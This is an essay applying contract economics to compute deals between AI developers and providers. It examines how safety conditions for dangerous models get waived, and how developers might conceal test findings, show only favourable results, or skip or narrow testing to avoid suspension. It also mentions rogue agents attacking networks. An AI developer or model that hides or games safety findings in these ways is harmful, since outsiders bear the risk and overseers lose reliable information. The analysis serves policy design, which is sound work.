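In Hart and Moore's model, a court can see whether a trade took place but not who refused it. If a training run never happened, the court would not know whether the provider had withheld the machines or the developer had declined to use them. *Option Contracts and Renegotiation* (Nöldeke and Schmidt, 1995) changes one assumption, letting the court verify delivery, and shows that a simple contract can then protect investment on both sides. The seller has an option to deliver, and the buyer pays one price if the seller delivers and another if it does not.

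The University of Helsinki's lecture notes *Nöldeke-Schmidt-model* (2005) give the payments case by case. In the example, the developer pays 40 if the provider delivers and nothing if it does not. Serving the run costs the provider 35, including the 10 it gives up by not renting the machines to someone else.

- If the run is worth 100, the provider delivers and collects 40.
- If the run turns out to be worth only 20, delivery would be wasteful, but the provider would still deliver to collect its 40. The developer pays it 5 to re-let the machines instead.
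- If electricity prices push the provider's cost up to 45, it will not deliver for 40. The parties raise the price to 45 and go ahead.

In each case the provider's profit depends only on the option price and its own costs. The developer keeps everything else, so it gets the full return on anything it spends to make the run more valuable. The provider would spend too little on cutting its costs if the option price were zero, and too much if the price were very high, because it would then always deliver, even when the run was not worth the cost. If the provider has a single best level of investment at each price, some price in between gets both companies to invest the right amount.

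An option contract also removes some threats. At a fee of 40, the provider earns 15 by serving the run and 10 by renting the machines to someone else, so a threat to withhold them is not credible. A vague safety condition can make the threat credible again if invoking it cancels the old price, so that the run can restart only under a new agreement. The provider then risks 5 for a chance to gain 27.5. If the old price applied again as soon as the suspension ended, the provider would have much less to bargain with. The 36% figure is based on the assumption that the old price does not apply again.

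Economists disagree about how to model a buyer that threatens to do something wasteful to improve its position. *Buyer-Option Contracts Restored* defends a model in which a contract still leads to the best outcome for both parties when it lets the buyer choose whether to accept delivery.

Damages can also deter a false alarm. Suppose a provider that wrongly invokes the condition must pay the developer's full lost profit of 60. A false alarm gains the provider 27.5, so it is not worth trying if the provider thinks its chance of losing in court is above about 46%. A vaguer condition lowers that chance. A cap on damages below 27.5 would make a false alarm profitable even if the provider were certain to lose.

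Edlin and Reichelstein compare two legal remedies. *Expectation damages* pay the victim of a breach what it would have earned from performance, and *specific performance* is a court order to do what the contract requires. A court setting expectation damages must estimate what the victim lost, which is hard to prove for an unfinished model. A court ordering specific performance normally needs to observe only delivery and payment, but with a safety condition it would also have to decide whether the trigger had occurred.

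Edlin and Reichelstein's main result is that a contract should commit the parties to a quantity of trade that balances two opposing effects on investment. Suppose a developer reserves 80 racks of servers, and the provider invests in better cooling, which lowers the cost of running each rack. If the developer later needs 100 racks, the two must bargain over the extra 20, and the provider loses part of the savings on those racks, which Edlin and Reichelstein call a "holdup tax". If the developer needs only 60, the provider can still claim its profit on all 80, including savings on the 20 unused racks, which they call a "breach subsidy". With the right number of racks in the contract, the tax and the subsidy balance on average, so the provider invests neither too much nor too little.

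A take-or-pay minimum works in a similar way. If a safety condition cancels the fees for idle racks, it removes part of the subsidy but not the tax, so the provider would invest less unless the parties raised the minimum to compensate.

If the contract sets the right quantity, either expectation damages or specific performance can lead one party to invest efficiently. When both parties have to invest, expectation damages generally fail, but specific performance can work if the parties always split the gains from renegotiation in the same proportion and if, roughly, an investment saves the same amount per unit however events turn out.

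Option contracts and damages don't prevent the waiver. They protect a company from a partner that breaks the deal, but here both companies want to waive the condition, so neither has a reason to sue. The outsiders are in the same position as before.

### Investments that mainly benefit the other party

Option contracts and damages work best when companies invest for their own benefit, as when a provider cuts its own costs. Safety spending often benefits the other party instead, which economists call *cooperative* investment. A provider might install hardware that protects a developer's model from theft, or a developer might pay for containment that keeps its agents out of the provider's network.

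Che and Hausch's *Cooperative Investments and the Value of Contracting* (1999) concludes that, for such investments, a contract adds no value over waiting and bargaining later if the parties cannot commit not to renegotiate.

For example, suppose the provider can spend 20 on security hardware that makes the run worth 30 more to the developer. Together they would gain 10. Under a fixed fee, the developer keeps the whole 30 and the provider gets nothing for its 20. With no contract, they bargain after the hardware is in place, and an equal split gives the provider 15, which is still less than it spent. The provider therefore doesn't buy the hardware in either case. The result applies when a court can't check that the hardware worked, since otherwise a contract could pay for it directly.

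An earlier version of the paper, from 1997, found that the parties could reach the efficient outcome if they could rule out renegotiation. The ability to renegotiate, which leads to the waiver in the example, therefore also discourages some investments in safety.

Later work qualifies this conclusion. Vercammen's *Cooperative Investment and the Value of Contracting with Transaction Costs* shows that contracts are generally useful if one party knows more than the other and closing the gap is expensive. Hoppe and Schmitz's *Can Contracts Solve the Holdup Problem?* reports a laboratory test in which option contracts raised cooperative investment, contrary to the standard prediction.

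Edlin and Hermalin, in *Contract Renegotiation in Agency Problems*, find that a test result indicating how much a party has invested can also restore efficient investment in many cases where an option contract alone cannot. If the test result is noisy, however, the contract needs terms so harsh that a court might consider them punitive and refuse to enforce them. Tests of AI models are noisy, so a court might refuse to enforce a safety condition that relied on heavy penalties for the same reason.

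### Unequal bargaining power and costly renegotiation

The example assumes an equal split. Edlin and Reichelstein offer some support for this, since each party in their model gets close to half the gain when the two take turns making offers. Many other models give the whole gain to one side. If the developer urgently needs compute, or the provider depends on one customer, the split could be anywhere in between.

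| Provider's share of the 65 | New fee | The developer invests 50 if it expects a false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 35 | however often |
| 25% | 51.25 | less than 89% of the time |
| 50% | 67.5 | less than 36% of the time |
| 75% | 83.75 | less than 23% of the time |
| 100% | 100 | less than 17% of the time |

Bargaining power strongly affects investment but does not affect the waiver. A provider with no share of the gain would have to accept less than the original 40, because its only alternative is to re-let the machines for 10. In every row, however, the companies gain 65 by waiving the condition, the outsiders lose 150, and the break-even share of the harm is still 43%.

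Owning part of the developer does not change that share either, as long as the provider and the developer's other owners can compensate each other through the fee. If the provider owned 24% of the developer, roughly Microsoft's stake in OpenAI, a fee of about 57 would split the gain equally. The provider would need a smaller fee increase than it would without the stake, because it gets back part of what the developer keeps.

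Competition between the companies does affect the waiver. Suppose the provider also sells models and would lose 20 in sales if the developer released its model. The joint gain falls to 45, and the companies refuse a waiver once they bear more than 30% of the harm. If the provider would lose more than 65, no fee the developer could afford would persuade it to waive. A provider that competes fiercely with the developer is therefore the most likely to enforce a safety condition, but also the most likely to invoke one against a safe model.

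Edlin and Reichelstein leave out the costs of negotiation and litigation, and so does the example. These costs would prevent the waiver only if they exceeded 65, which is more than the original fee. Ordinary legal costs would be far too small to do this for contracts as large as those between Anthropic and SpaceX, which the two companies amended within months.

Both companies may know that the model is dangerous while only the developer knows what the run is worth to it, and the provider's ignorance can be a bigger obstacle to a deal than cost. Suppose the provider thinks the run is equally likely to be worth 50 or 100 and can make one final offer. If it asks for 50, the developer always accepts and the provider earns 25. If it asks for 100, the developer accepts half the time. The provider then earns 75 from a deal or 10 from re-letting, an average of 42.5. It therefore asks for 100, and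 half the time the talks fail and the suspension stands. When that happens the outsiders are safe, but only because the run was worth too little to the developer, however dangerous the model is.

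## Hidden findings: when a developer reports, conceals or does not test

Developers run most of the tests on their own models, so a developer may be the only party that knows about a finding. If it stays silent, the provider can't enforce the safety condition that the finding would trigger, or sell a waiver of it. Economists showed in 1981 that others can sometimes infer this kind of hidden information from a party's silence, but their argument depends on conditions that a compute contract may not meet.

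### How silence can reveal a bad result

Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, imagines a monopolist selling boxes that can hold up to 100 apples. The seller knows how many are in each box. He can label a box vaguely or leave it unlabelled, but he cannot lie. If he promises at least six apples, buyers will expect exactly six, because a seller with seven would have promised seven and charged more. If there is no label, they will expect an empty box. The seller therefore does best to print the exact number. Economists call this *unravelling*. Sellers with the fullest boxes label them first, which lowers what buyers expect from the unlabelled boxes, so sellers with the next-fullest boxes label theirs too, and so on until only empty boxes are unlabelled.

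Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reaches the same result for a salesman who may withhold data about his product but may not misreport it. The salesman discloses everything relevant as long as the buyer responds sensibly to every possible report.

A compute provider could use the same logic. Suppose a test scores models for danger from 0 to 100, and the provider supplies compute only for models it believes score below 50. Every developer with a score below 50 will report it, so the provider can treat silence as a score of 50 or more. But this works only if the contract stops the run when a developer reports no score. If it suspends compute only after someone reports a danger, a developer with a score of 50 or more can keep its compute by not reporting the result.

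Grossman also assumes that anyone can check the seller's statement afterwards at almost no cost, as with a diamond's weight. A doctor's claim to be "the best ulcer doctor in the world" is too vague to check, and a developer's claim that its model is safe is closer to the doctor's claim.

A provider may also lack the time to read every test result. In a second version of Milgrom's model, the buyer can take in only some of the data, and the salesman shows him the most favourable part. If a developer ran 200 tests and the provider could study only ten, the developer would show it the ten best results. The provider could infer that the other 190 were no better than the worst of those ten, but not how much worse they were.

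### When silence has an innocent explanation

Milgrom points out that his argument assumes the buyer can verify the statement "I have reported everything I know". In practice, a compute provider can rarely verify this about a developer. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers withhold information that would move their company's share price, such as earnings forecasts. If investors can't tell whether a manager has any news, a manager with bad news can pass for one with none. *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty* gives the example of a seller whose quality test is sometimes inconclusive. He announces good results and says nothing about bad ones, so when he is silent, buyers can't tell whether the result was bad or inconclusive.

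How much a provider can learn from a developer's silence depends on how likely the developer is to have a test result. In the table below, the provider initially believes there is a 20% chance the model is dangerous, and the developer shows every good result and hides every bad one.

| Chance that the developer has a conclusive result | Provider's estimate of the danger after silence |
|---|---|
| 100% | 100% |
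| 90% | 71% |
| 50% | 33% |
| 10% | 22% |

In the first row, silence reveals that the developer is hiding a finding. In the third row, if a provider suspended every silent developer, two out of three suspensions would stop a safe model.

A provider would therefore learn something from knowing that a conclusive test had taken place, even if it could not see the result. Dye finds in a later paper, *Investor Sophistication and Voluntary Disclosures*, that firms withhold less as investors become more likely to know whether the firm has received information.

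### What a developer gains by concealing

In the example from the previous section, a dangerous run is worth $100 million to the developer, and the fee is $40 million. If the developer conceals the finding, it keeps $60 million. If it reports the finding and buys a waiver at the new fee of $67.5 million, it keeps $32.5 million, so it gains $27.5 million by concealing the finding. If nobody can waive the condition, reporting leaves the developer with nothing, and it gains the full $60 million by concealing the finding.

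A large enough penalty can remove the developer's temptation to conceal a finding. Suppose the developer has already finished the run when someone discovers the concealment, and it pays the penalty from its other funds. If the chance of detection is 10%, the penalty must be more than ten times what the developer gains by concealing the finding.

| Chance of detection | Penalty needed if a waiver is for sale | Penalty needed if nobody can waive the condition |
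|---|---|---|
| 10% | more than 275 | more than 600 |
| 25% | more than 110 | more than 240 |
| 50% | more than 55 | more than 120 |
| 90% | more than 31 | more than 67 |

A penalty of 600 is six times what the run is worth. If the contract capped penalties at 100, the chance of detection would have to exceed 27.5% if the developer can buy a waiver and 60% if it cannot. So a firmer condition needs better detection, larger penalties or both.

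A condition that the parties can waive is cheaper but does little for outsiders. If the developer reported honestly, the parties would waive the condition, and outsiders would lose 150, just as they would if the developer had said nothing. The penalty of 275 would protect only the provider's chance to charge for the waiver.

A take-or-pay clause, under which the developer owes its fee of 40 even during a suspension, makes concealment more tempting. A developer that reports a finding loses 40 if nobody can waive the condition, or 7.5 if it buys a waiver at the higher fee of 107.5. Concealing the finding now gains it 100 more than reporting without a waiver, or 67.5 more than reporting with one. At a 10% chance of detection, the penalty needed to deter concealment must exceed 1,000 in the first case and 675 in the second. Cancelling fees during a suspension therefore encourages honest reports,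 but also the false ones described in the previous section.

The provider's incentive to look for a finding depends on whether it can sell a waiver. If it can, proof of the danger raises its profit from 15 to 42.5, so it would pay up to 27.5 for that proof. If nobody can waive the condition, the same proof stops the run and the provider earns 10 from re-letting the machines instead of 15, so it would rather not know. A condition that nobody can waive therefore needs more detection but gives the provider less reason to look, unless the provider receives the penalty. Someone else could do the checking instead.

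### The option of not testing

A developer can avoid a penalty for concealing findings by not testing, because it then has no findings to conceal. *Optimal disclosure decisions when there are penalties for nondisclosure* makes this point about sellers in general, who can escape liability either by disclosing what they learn or by not learning it.

Suppose a test costs 1, there is a 20% chance that the model is dangerous, and nobody can waive the condition. A developer that skips the test earns 60. One that tests and reports honestly earns 60 only when the model is safe, so it averages 48, or 47 after the cost of the test. Testing therefore leaves the developer 13 worse off on average. If a waiver were for sale, the difference would be 6.5.

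The firm condition also gives the developers whose models most need testing the least reason to test, because the expected loss from testing rises with the chance of a bad result. Leaving aside the price of the test, a developer expects to lose 1.2 by testing if it sees a 2% chance of a bad result, and 30 if it sees a 50% chance.

In *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*, Polinsky and Shavell (2006) study this trade-off for firms that can pay to learn how much harm their product does. If the law makes firms disclose whatever they learn, fewer of them test, because they can't hide a bad result. If disclosure is voluntary, more firms test, and consumers hear more good news but no bad news. Consumers can draw only a limited conclusion from a firm's silence, because the firm may not have tested. Polinsky and Shavell conclude that either rule can be better for society.

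Earlier work favoured compulsory disclosure by sellers. In the model in Shavell's *Acquisition and Disclosure of Information Prior to Sale* (1994), voluntary disclosure gives people too much incentive to gather information. Polinsky and Shavell explain that compulsory disclosure works well when applied to sellers in that model because sellers can charge buyers for the full benefit of a purchase, and so they test as much as is best for society.

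That result assumes that the seller knows no more than the buyer before investigating. Bar-Gill and Porat (2017) show in *Disclosure Rules in Contract Law* that compulsory disclosure no longer gives the best outcome if the seller already knows more. A developer that has trained several generations of models probably has a fair idea of what a formal test will show, so it can avoid the tests it expects to fail.

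In these models, consumers also have some power because they buy less of a product they distrust. The outsiders to a compute contract may buy nothing from the developer, in which case it loses no sales to them by leaving an AI model untested.

A contract could require the developer to test, but the developer would still influence how thorough the tests were. For example, GPT-6 Astra refused most prohibited cyber requests when OpenAI tested it in its ordinary form. A developer that tested only a model's ordinary form could meet a loosely worded duty to test and find little.

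### Bargaining with a developer that knows more

A developer that asks for a waiver reveals that it probably needs one. The provider can then raise its price, so the developer has reason to be careful about what it asks for and accepts.

Suppose again that the provider thinks a suspended run is equally likely to be worth 50 or 100, but can now make more than one offer. If every developer with a run worth 100 agreed to pay 100 for the compute, the provider would take a refusal as proof that the run was worth only 50 and cut its price, so a developer with a run worth 100 would do better to refuse at first. In *Contract Renegotiation and Coasian Dynamics*, Hart and Tirole (1987) study a buyer whose valuation gradually becomes known through trade. The parties may be unable to commit at the start not to take advantage of what they learn. If they can renegotiate a long-term contract, the outcome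 under the best such contract closely resembles what happens when the seller cannot commit to future prices at all.

A contract can reveal a finding even if nobody asks for a waiver. Suppose it lets a developer with a bad result keep a quarter of the machines to repair the model. Once the developer chooses that option, the provider knows about the finding, and both companies have reason to restart the full run at a new price. Dewatripont (1989), in *Renegotiation and Information Revelation Over Time*, finds this pattern in labour contracts when only the firm knows how profitable it is. The information revealed through the contract creates opportunities for both sides to gain by renegotiating. The companies can therefore renegotiate away a clause designed to reveal findings as soon as it reveals one.

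Long contracts give developers another reason to stay silent. A developer that admits in the first year that its models are becoming dangerous may face harsher terms in the second, a problem economists call the *ratchet effect*. Laffont and Tirole (1988) find that people who expect this tend to hide their abilities in the first period, so that those with different abilities behave alike.

Hidden information can also lead the parties to the wrong agreement. Suppose the provider would suffer some of the harm from a dangerous model, for instance through attacks on its own network. The developer knows whether that harm would be 10 or 80, but the provider doesn't. The provider will agree to a waiver only if the fee covers the harm it expects plus 35 for its running costs and the rent it gives up. The developer can pay up to 100.

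- If the provider knew that the harm was 10, it would accept a fee of 45, and the run would restart.
- If it knew that the harm was 80, it would need 115, and the suspension would stand.
- If it thinks the two are equally likely, it needs 80. The developer can pay that, so the run restarts even when the harm is 80 and the waiver leaves the two companies worse off in total.
- If it thinks there is an 80% chance of the higher harm, it needs 101. The talks fail even when the harm is only 10.

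Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved a more general result in 1983. If a buyer and seller each have a private valuation, and it is uncertain whether a sale would benefit them, no bargaining procedure can guarantee every worthwhile sale without forcing someone to take part or bringing in outside money. For example, if the buyer's value and the seller's cost are each equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 100, even the best procedure produces a sale only when the value exceeds the cost by at least 25, so about 44% of worthwhile sales never happen.

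The theorem matters less when both companies know that a waiver at some price would benefit them both. If a run is worth at least 50 and the provider needs only 35, a fixed price of 45 would always produce a deal. Talks could still fail because one side held out for more, but the hidden information would not make failure unavoidable. With expensive training runs, both companies may often know that such a price exists.

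A failed renegotiation between the companies can protect outsiders. In a separate paper in the *Review of Economic Studies*, Dewatripont considers an established firm that signs a labour contract committing it to high output if a rival enters the market, to deter the rival from entering. If the firm and its workers know the same facts, they will renegotiate the contract once the rival has entered, so the threat is not credible. If one side has private information, the commitment can survive. For example, the workers may suspect that a firm asking to cut output is only pretending that business is bad. Distrust between the parties can also keep a safety condition in place, although that condition is meant to protect outsiders and Dewatripont's contract is meant to harm one.

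### Why a less informed provider might get strict conditions

Lenders also contract with companies that know more than they do, and their loans often include *covenants*, which restrict what the borrower may do. *Design and Renegotiation of Debt Covenants* (Gârleanu and Zwiebel, 2003) explains why the less-informed party might receive stricter rights than it needs.

In their model, a borrower will later have a chance to expand its business. By then both sides can see whether expansion is worthwhile, but they can't write that test into the contract. They can only specify who decides. Expansion also shifts some wealth from the lender to the borrower, for example by making the firm riskier, and only the borrower knows how much. A borrower that could shift very little wants to prove it, so it gives the lender the right to refuse the expansion.

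This example applies their equations to a compute contract, using invented numbers. Expanding a developer's work would shift between 0 and 40 of losses onto the provider, with every amount equally likely. There is a 75% chance that expansion will turn out to be worth 20 to the two companies together and a 25% chance it will cost them 20. Renegotiating costs 10 in total, including 4 for the provider to find out how much it would lose. Finding that out before signing would cost 8.

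If both companies knew the loss at signing, the developer would always keep the right to decide. Giving that right to the provider would raise the chance of renegotiation from 25% to 75%. Each renegotiation would cost only 6 because the provider would have nothing left to find out, and the higher chance of renegotiation would add 3 to the average cost.

When only the developer knows, each renegotiation costs the full 10, so giving the right away costs an extra 5 on average. The provider charges every developer that keeps the right for the average loss within that group. Developers that would shift more than 30 therefore keep the right and pay for an average loss of 35. A developer that would shift exactly 30 would be overcharged by 5, which equals the extra cost of giving the right away. One that would shift only 10 would be overcharged by 25, so it accepts the strict condition instead.

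Three-quarters of developers therefore accept strict conditions. The provider then waives the condition, for a payment, in the 75% of cases where expansion turns out to be worthwhile. In the published version, Garleanu and Zwiebel (2009) argue that this fits the evidence on loans, where covenants start out very tight and lenders often waive them. On this view, a condition can be useful even if it is often waived, because developers accept it partly to show that they have little to hide.

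Hold-up theory tends to predict the opposite, with control going to the party whose effort matters more to the project. That party is usually the borrower in a loan and could well be the developer in a compute contract.

The model may also help explain why strict safety conditions are hard to find in published compute contracts. If the provider's possible loss ranged only from 0 to 4, every developer in the example would keep the right to decide, because none could be overcharged by more than 2. CoreWeave, which gave up almost every right to switch off OpenAI's servers, might have bargained harder if it had expected to bear much of the harm from a dangerous AI model.

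The model fits capability findings poorly in one respect. In the model, the borrower already has its private information when it signs, and both sides later observe whether expansion is worthwhile. If a developer does not disclose a test, only the developer knows the result, and a provider with a strict right to refuse would not know when to use it.

### What a proposed condition suggests about the developer

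Proposing a safety condition can also make a developer look worse. Spier (1992), in *Incomplete Contracts and Signaling*, shows that people may leave terms out of a contract because of what those terms would suggest about them. Her result depends on terms costing something to draft or enforce. Hidden information then leaves more gaps in contracts than there would be if everyone knew the same facts.

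A clause might cancel the developer's fee of 40 if a finding suspends the run. This protection is worth about 0.8 to a developer with a 2% chance of such a finding and about 12 to one with a 30% chance. If the provider assumes that only worried developers ask for the clause, it will charge close to 12. At that price the safer developer leaves the clause out, and if it then finds a danger, it has to pay for idle machines or keep quiet.

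Whether a proposal reassures the provider depends on who benefits from the clause. Giving the provider a right to stop the work hurts a dangerous developer more than a safe one, so offering it is a good sign, as in Gârleanu and Zwiebel's model. A request to cancel the fees is a bad sign because a dangerous developer benefits more from cancellation. If a developer proposes a clause that does both, the proposal is hard to interpret. An industry standard that put the same clause in every contract would avoid the problem, since no developer would have to propose it.

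### Liability and reputation as reasons to report

The calculations so far assume that the developer pays nothing for harm to outsiders. If a court would make it pay 20% of the outsiders' loss of 150, a dangerous run would earn it 30 instead of 60, and concealing a finding under a firm condition would gain it only 30. If it had to pay more than 40%, it would lose money on the run and would suspend it even if no contract required it to.

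Liability also makes testing worthwhile. If the developer had to pay for all the harm and there was a 20% chance that the model was dangerous, a test would save it 18 on average, because it could avoid a loss of 90 one time in five. If it had to pay for half the harm, the test would save it 3 on average. *Exposure to the unexpected* reaches a similar conclusion for contracts in which only one party can gather information. That party has more reason to gather and disclose it when it is more exposed to surprises than its partner.

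Polinsky and Shavell find that if firms must compensate consumers for all harm, it does not matter whether the law requires disclosure, because consumers are protected either way. This would not hold for a developer that would go bankrupt before paying for all the harm.

Developers can also accept liability by contract. Grossman's second argument is that when nobody can check a product's quality but everyone can see it break down, buyers will distrust a seller that offers less than a full warranty. A provider that cannot judge a model's capabilities could ask the developer to pay for any break-in by its agents, and treat a refusal as a warning. Such a promise would help outsiders only if it covered their losses as well as the provider's.

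A developer that is caught could also lose future business. With a 10% chance of detection, this threat alone would deter a developer that stood to lose more than 275, the profit on nearly five runs like the one in the example. If nobody could waive the condition, the loss would have to be the profit on ten such runs. A developer that plans to train models for decades has that much at stake. But providers may be reluctant to drop a large customer, so the threat probably depends more on the developer's own customers, its investors and governments.

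If a government institute tested the same model, the developer could become more forthcoming about its own results, provided that it would be penalized for hiding them. Kartik, Lee and Suen (2019), in *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating and Applications to Communication Games*, find that, under some conditions, when concealment is costly, each informed party reveals more if the others reveal more. The effect reverses when disclosure costs money.

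OpenAI announced its finding about Astra quickly and apparently by choice, but it had a commercial reason to, because some customers wanted the same ability for defence. As far as the public record shows, the announcement also gave no compute provider a right to stop the work or raise the price. A developer under a firm safety condition would have had much more to lose by announcing such a finding.

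## Contract designs meant to survive renegotiation

The previous two sections sometimes assumed a *firm* safety condition, meaning one that nobody can waive. But if only the developer and the provider signed a contract, they can agree to replace any clause in it. Economists have studied contracts that might survive renegotiation, and some of their designs could be adapted to compute. The designs that protect outsiders mostly depend on somebody other than the two companies.

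### What renegotiation-proof means

In *Implementation and Renegotiation*, Maskin and Moore (1999) describe renegotiation as a function, *h*. Let θ stand for the facts that the parties learn after signing, such as whether a model is dangerous, and let *a* stand for what the contract prescribes. After renegotiation, the parties end up with *h*(*a*, θ). Maskin and Moore assume that:

- both parties can predict this outcome;
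- neither does worse than under the original contract;
- no further change could help one party without hurting the other.

A contract that prescribes *a*(θ) is renegotiation-proof if *h*(*a*(θ), θ) = *a*(θ) for every θ, meaning that the parties do not change the contract whatever they learn.

The safety condition in the running example fails this test. If the model is dangerous, the condition requires suspension with no fee, but the two companies together gain $65 million by waiving it. If they split that gain equally, *h* replaces the suspension with a run at a fee of $67.5 million.

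Letting the run continue after a dangerous finding and raising the fee to 67.5 would make the contract renegotiation-proof. The companies would have no reason to change it, but the outsiders would still lose 150.

The same method works for any contract that the parties would renegotiate. Someone who can predict the new deal can write it into the original contract, with the same outcome. Economists call this the *renegotiation-proofness principle*. They can use it to work out which outcomes the parties can reach by studying only the contracts that nobody would renegotiate, but it does not give the parties any new power to bind themselves.

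### What two companies can achieve alone

Under Maskin and Moore's assumptions, no contract between the two companies alone can keep a dangerous but profitable run suspended, because the companies will always renegotiate to resume it. In practice, renegotiation sometimes fails, and Maskin and Moore acknowledge that more outcomes would be attainable if renegotiation were inefficient.

Renegotiation can also stop the companies from protecting their own investments. In an earlier example, a provider could spend 20 on security hardware worth 30 to the developer, but would recover only 15 if a court could not check the hardware.

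Setting a high price and letting the developer refuse delivery does not help, because the developer would refuse even with the hardware in place and then bargain the price down. Maskin and Moore prove that no two-party contract does better in this setting if both parties are risk-neutral and split the gains equally. The provider can never recover more than half the benefit it creates for the developer.

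A third party can solve this problem without knowing anything about the hardware. Suppose the job is worth 30 to the developer without the hardware and 60 with it, and the provider has no other costs. The provider announces whether it has installed the hardware. If it says no, the price is 30. If it says yes, the developer can either pay 60 or challenge the claim. A challenge cancels the sale, and the developer must pay the third party 40. The developer and provider can then negotiate a new sale and split the gain equally.

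- If the hardware is there, the developer breaks even by paying 60. By challenging, it would pay 40 and gain 30 from the new bargain, a loss of 10. It therefore pays.
- If the hardware is missing, the developer would lose 30 by paying and only 25 by challenging. It challenges, and the provider ends up with 15 instead of the 30 it would have received by telling the truth.

The provider therefore installs the hardware and keeps 40 after its costs, instead of 30 without it. At signing, the companies can agree on a separate payment to share that gain.

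Maskin and Moore warn that the third party might collude with one of the other parties. Suppose it secretly promises to return 35 of the 40 to the developer. The developer can then challenge an honest provider at a net cost of 5, bargain the price down to 30 and come out 25 ahead. The third party keeps 5, and the provider would have been better off not buying the hardware.

Maskin and Moore's joint paper assumes that parties cannot commit not to renegotiate. Maskin has argued elsewhere that fully rational parties ought to be able to, and Moore has published a rebuttal.

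In 2002 Ilya Segal and Michael Whinston developed a way to calculate which payoffs two parties can reach when they renegotiate bad outcomes. They used it to find cases in which a simple contract does as well as one with elaborate rounds of reports and challenges.

What the parties can achieve also depends on when they can renegotiate. Göller's *Contract, Renegotiation, and Holdup* cites a 2007 result by Watson that parties can achieve the most when they cannot renegotiate, less when they can do so before the contract's procedure runs, and the least when they can do so afterwards. An automatic shutdown still lets them renegotiate afterwards, because the provider can switch the machines back on. Automatically deleting the half-trained model would prevent that, but it would also destroy safe models after false alarms. The companies could also still drop the clause before the test. If they thought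 there was a 20% chance of a bad result, dropping it would gain them 13 on average.

### Contracts that set the rules for bargaining

Philippe Aghion, Mathias Dewatripont and Patrick Rey proposed in 1994 that a contract could control renegotiation instead of preventing it. The contract would specify what happens if talks fail and which party has the bargaining power. Well-chosen terms can give both parties the right incentives to invest.

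A compute contract could give the developer all the bargaining power in renegotiation. If the provider falsely invoked the safety condition, it would have to accept a new fee of 35, which would leave it with 10 instead of the 15 it earns at the old fee, so it would have no reason to raise a false alarm. The developer would gain 5 from a false alarm, so something else would have to deter it from raising one.

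This design serves the joint interest of the two companies. They still gain 65 by waiving the condition when the model is dangerous, and outsiders still lose 150. Maskin and Moore add that Aghion and his colleagues do not consider what happens if the parties abandon their contract altogether. Two companies could abandon theirs if both wanted to escape its bargaining rules.

### A veto for the people at risk

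A contract could require that someone who represents the people at risk consent to any renegotiation. As in the discussion of Coase, the companies could offer at most 65 for that consent, which is too little to cover a harm of 150. Trade unions had a somewhat similar role in the Bangladesh Accord on factory safety, which a later section examines.

The representative needs a stake in preventing the harm. If the veto belongs to a charity that loses nothing when a cyberattack succeeds, the companies could buy its consent with a donation of 20. They could also buy the consent of a representative that stood to lose 40, but not of one that stood to lose more than 65.

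The veto must cover cancellation as well as waivers, or the companies could bypass the representative by cancelling the contract and signing a new one. The representative also has to see the test results, since a developer that conceals a finding never asks for a waiver. The next section discusses whether a court would let an outsider enforce such a right.

A representative can also block a safe run to demand a share of the gain. If a false alarm stops the work and all three parties split the gain of 65 equally, the developer gets about 21.7, which is about 28.3 less than the 50 it spent on preparations. The contract could forbid the representative from taking money, but some payments are reasonable. If there is a 20% chance of harm, the expected loss is 30, and the companies could compensate the outsiders in full and still profit. A representative who could not accept compensation for them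 might refuse a run that everyone would prefer.

### Paying an outsider when the companies waive

Another option is to require the companies to pay 100 to a fund for victims of cyberattacks whenever they waive the condition. The waiver would gain them 65 and cost them 100, so they would appear to have no reason to agree to it.

But the fund receives nothing if the suspension stands, so the companies can offer it 30 to give up its claim to the full 100. The fund is then 30 better off, the companies keep 35, and the run goes ahead. Even if the fund passes the whole 30 on to the victims, they are still 120 short.

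The third party in Maskin and Moore's hardware example has the same weakness. A payment to an outsider deters the companies only if the outsider cannot agree to take less. A law that fixed the payment and sent it to the public treasury might prevent such an agreement, but the protection would then come more from the law than from the contract. The companies could instead promise to pay the fund for keeping the suspension in place, but they would have to promise more than 65 for it to refuse the most they could pay for a waiver.

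### Requiring many parties to consent

*The Design of Corporate Debt Structure and Bankruptcy* (2010) reports that renegotiating a company's loans usually involves substantial friction, which grows with the number of creditors. One important reason is that an individual creditor can hold out for a better deal. Without that friction, the number of creditors would not matter.

The same applies to a waiver that needs many signatures. If bargaining cost nothing and none of the signatories bore any of the harm, they would divide the 65 among themselves and the run would continue. The talks might fail if each signatory insisted on a large share. If each wanted 15, the companies could pay four of them (60 in total) but not five (75).

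Signatories may also refuse because of delays or mistakes. If each one independently has a 10% chance of refusing, all of them will agree 59% of the time when there are five, 35% when there are ten, and 12% when there are twenty.

These refusals don't depend on whether the model is dangerous, so they stop safe and dangerous runs equally often. *Optimal Debt Structure and the Number of Creditors* (Bolton and Scharfstein, 1996) describes a similar trade-off. Debt that is hard to renegotiate deters a manager from defaulting, but it is costly when the default is beyond the manager's control. The best arrangement balances deterrence against this cost.

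It therefore matters who has to sign. Lenders and shareholders will often favour continuing the run because they want the developer to earn enough to pay them. Other customers on the same network would have more reason to refuse, because a rogue model might attack them first.

### Liability, deposits and insurance

Liability stops a waiver only if the companies expect to pay more than the 65 they would gain from it, and can afford to. They could deposit the money in advance with an independent agent. If harm is certain, a deposit of 70 is enough, because a waiver would gain them 65 and lose them 70. If the chance of harm is one in two, the deposit must be more than 130. The agent must also refuse to return the money early, even if both companies ask for it.

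Insurance can make a waiver more attractive. Suppose an insurer thinks there is a 20% chance of danger and charges a premium of 30 to cover the full harm of 150. Once the companies have paid the premium, the harm costs them nothing more, so they will be willing to waive the condition after a bad test.

The insurer, however, would lose 150, so it would refuse anything the companies could offer, which makes it a good candidate for the veto. If its policy paid only up to 50, it would accept an offer of 55 and leave the victims with 100 of uninsured losses. The policy limit has to be above 65 when harm is certain and, as with the deposit, above 130 when the chance of harm is one in two.

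### Releasing compute in stages

A provider could release compute quarter by quarter, and only after the developer supplies new test results. A developer that reported nothing would then receive no more compute, so one with good results would have a reason to report them.

The companies can still agree to skip a test, and the temptation grows as the run goes on. Suppose the four stages cost the same and the model is worth 100 only when training is complete. The companies then gain more from continuing at each successive stage, because less of the cost remains.

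| Before stage | Remaining cost, including lost re-letting | Joint gain from continuing | Share of the harm that would stop a waiver |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35 | 65 | 43% |
| 2 | 26.25 | 73.75 | 49% |
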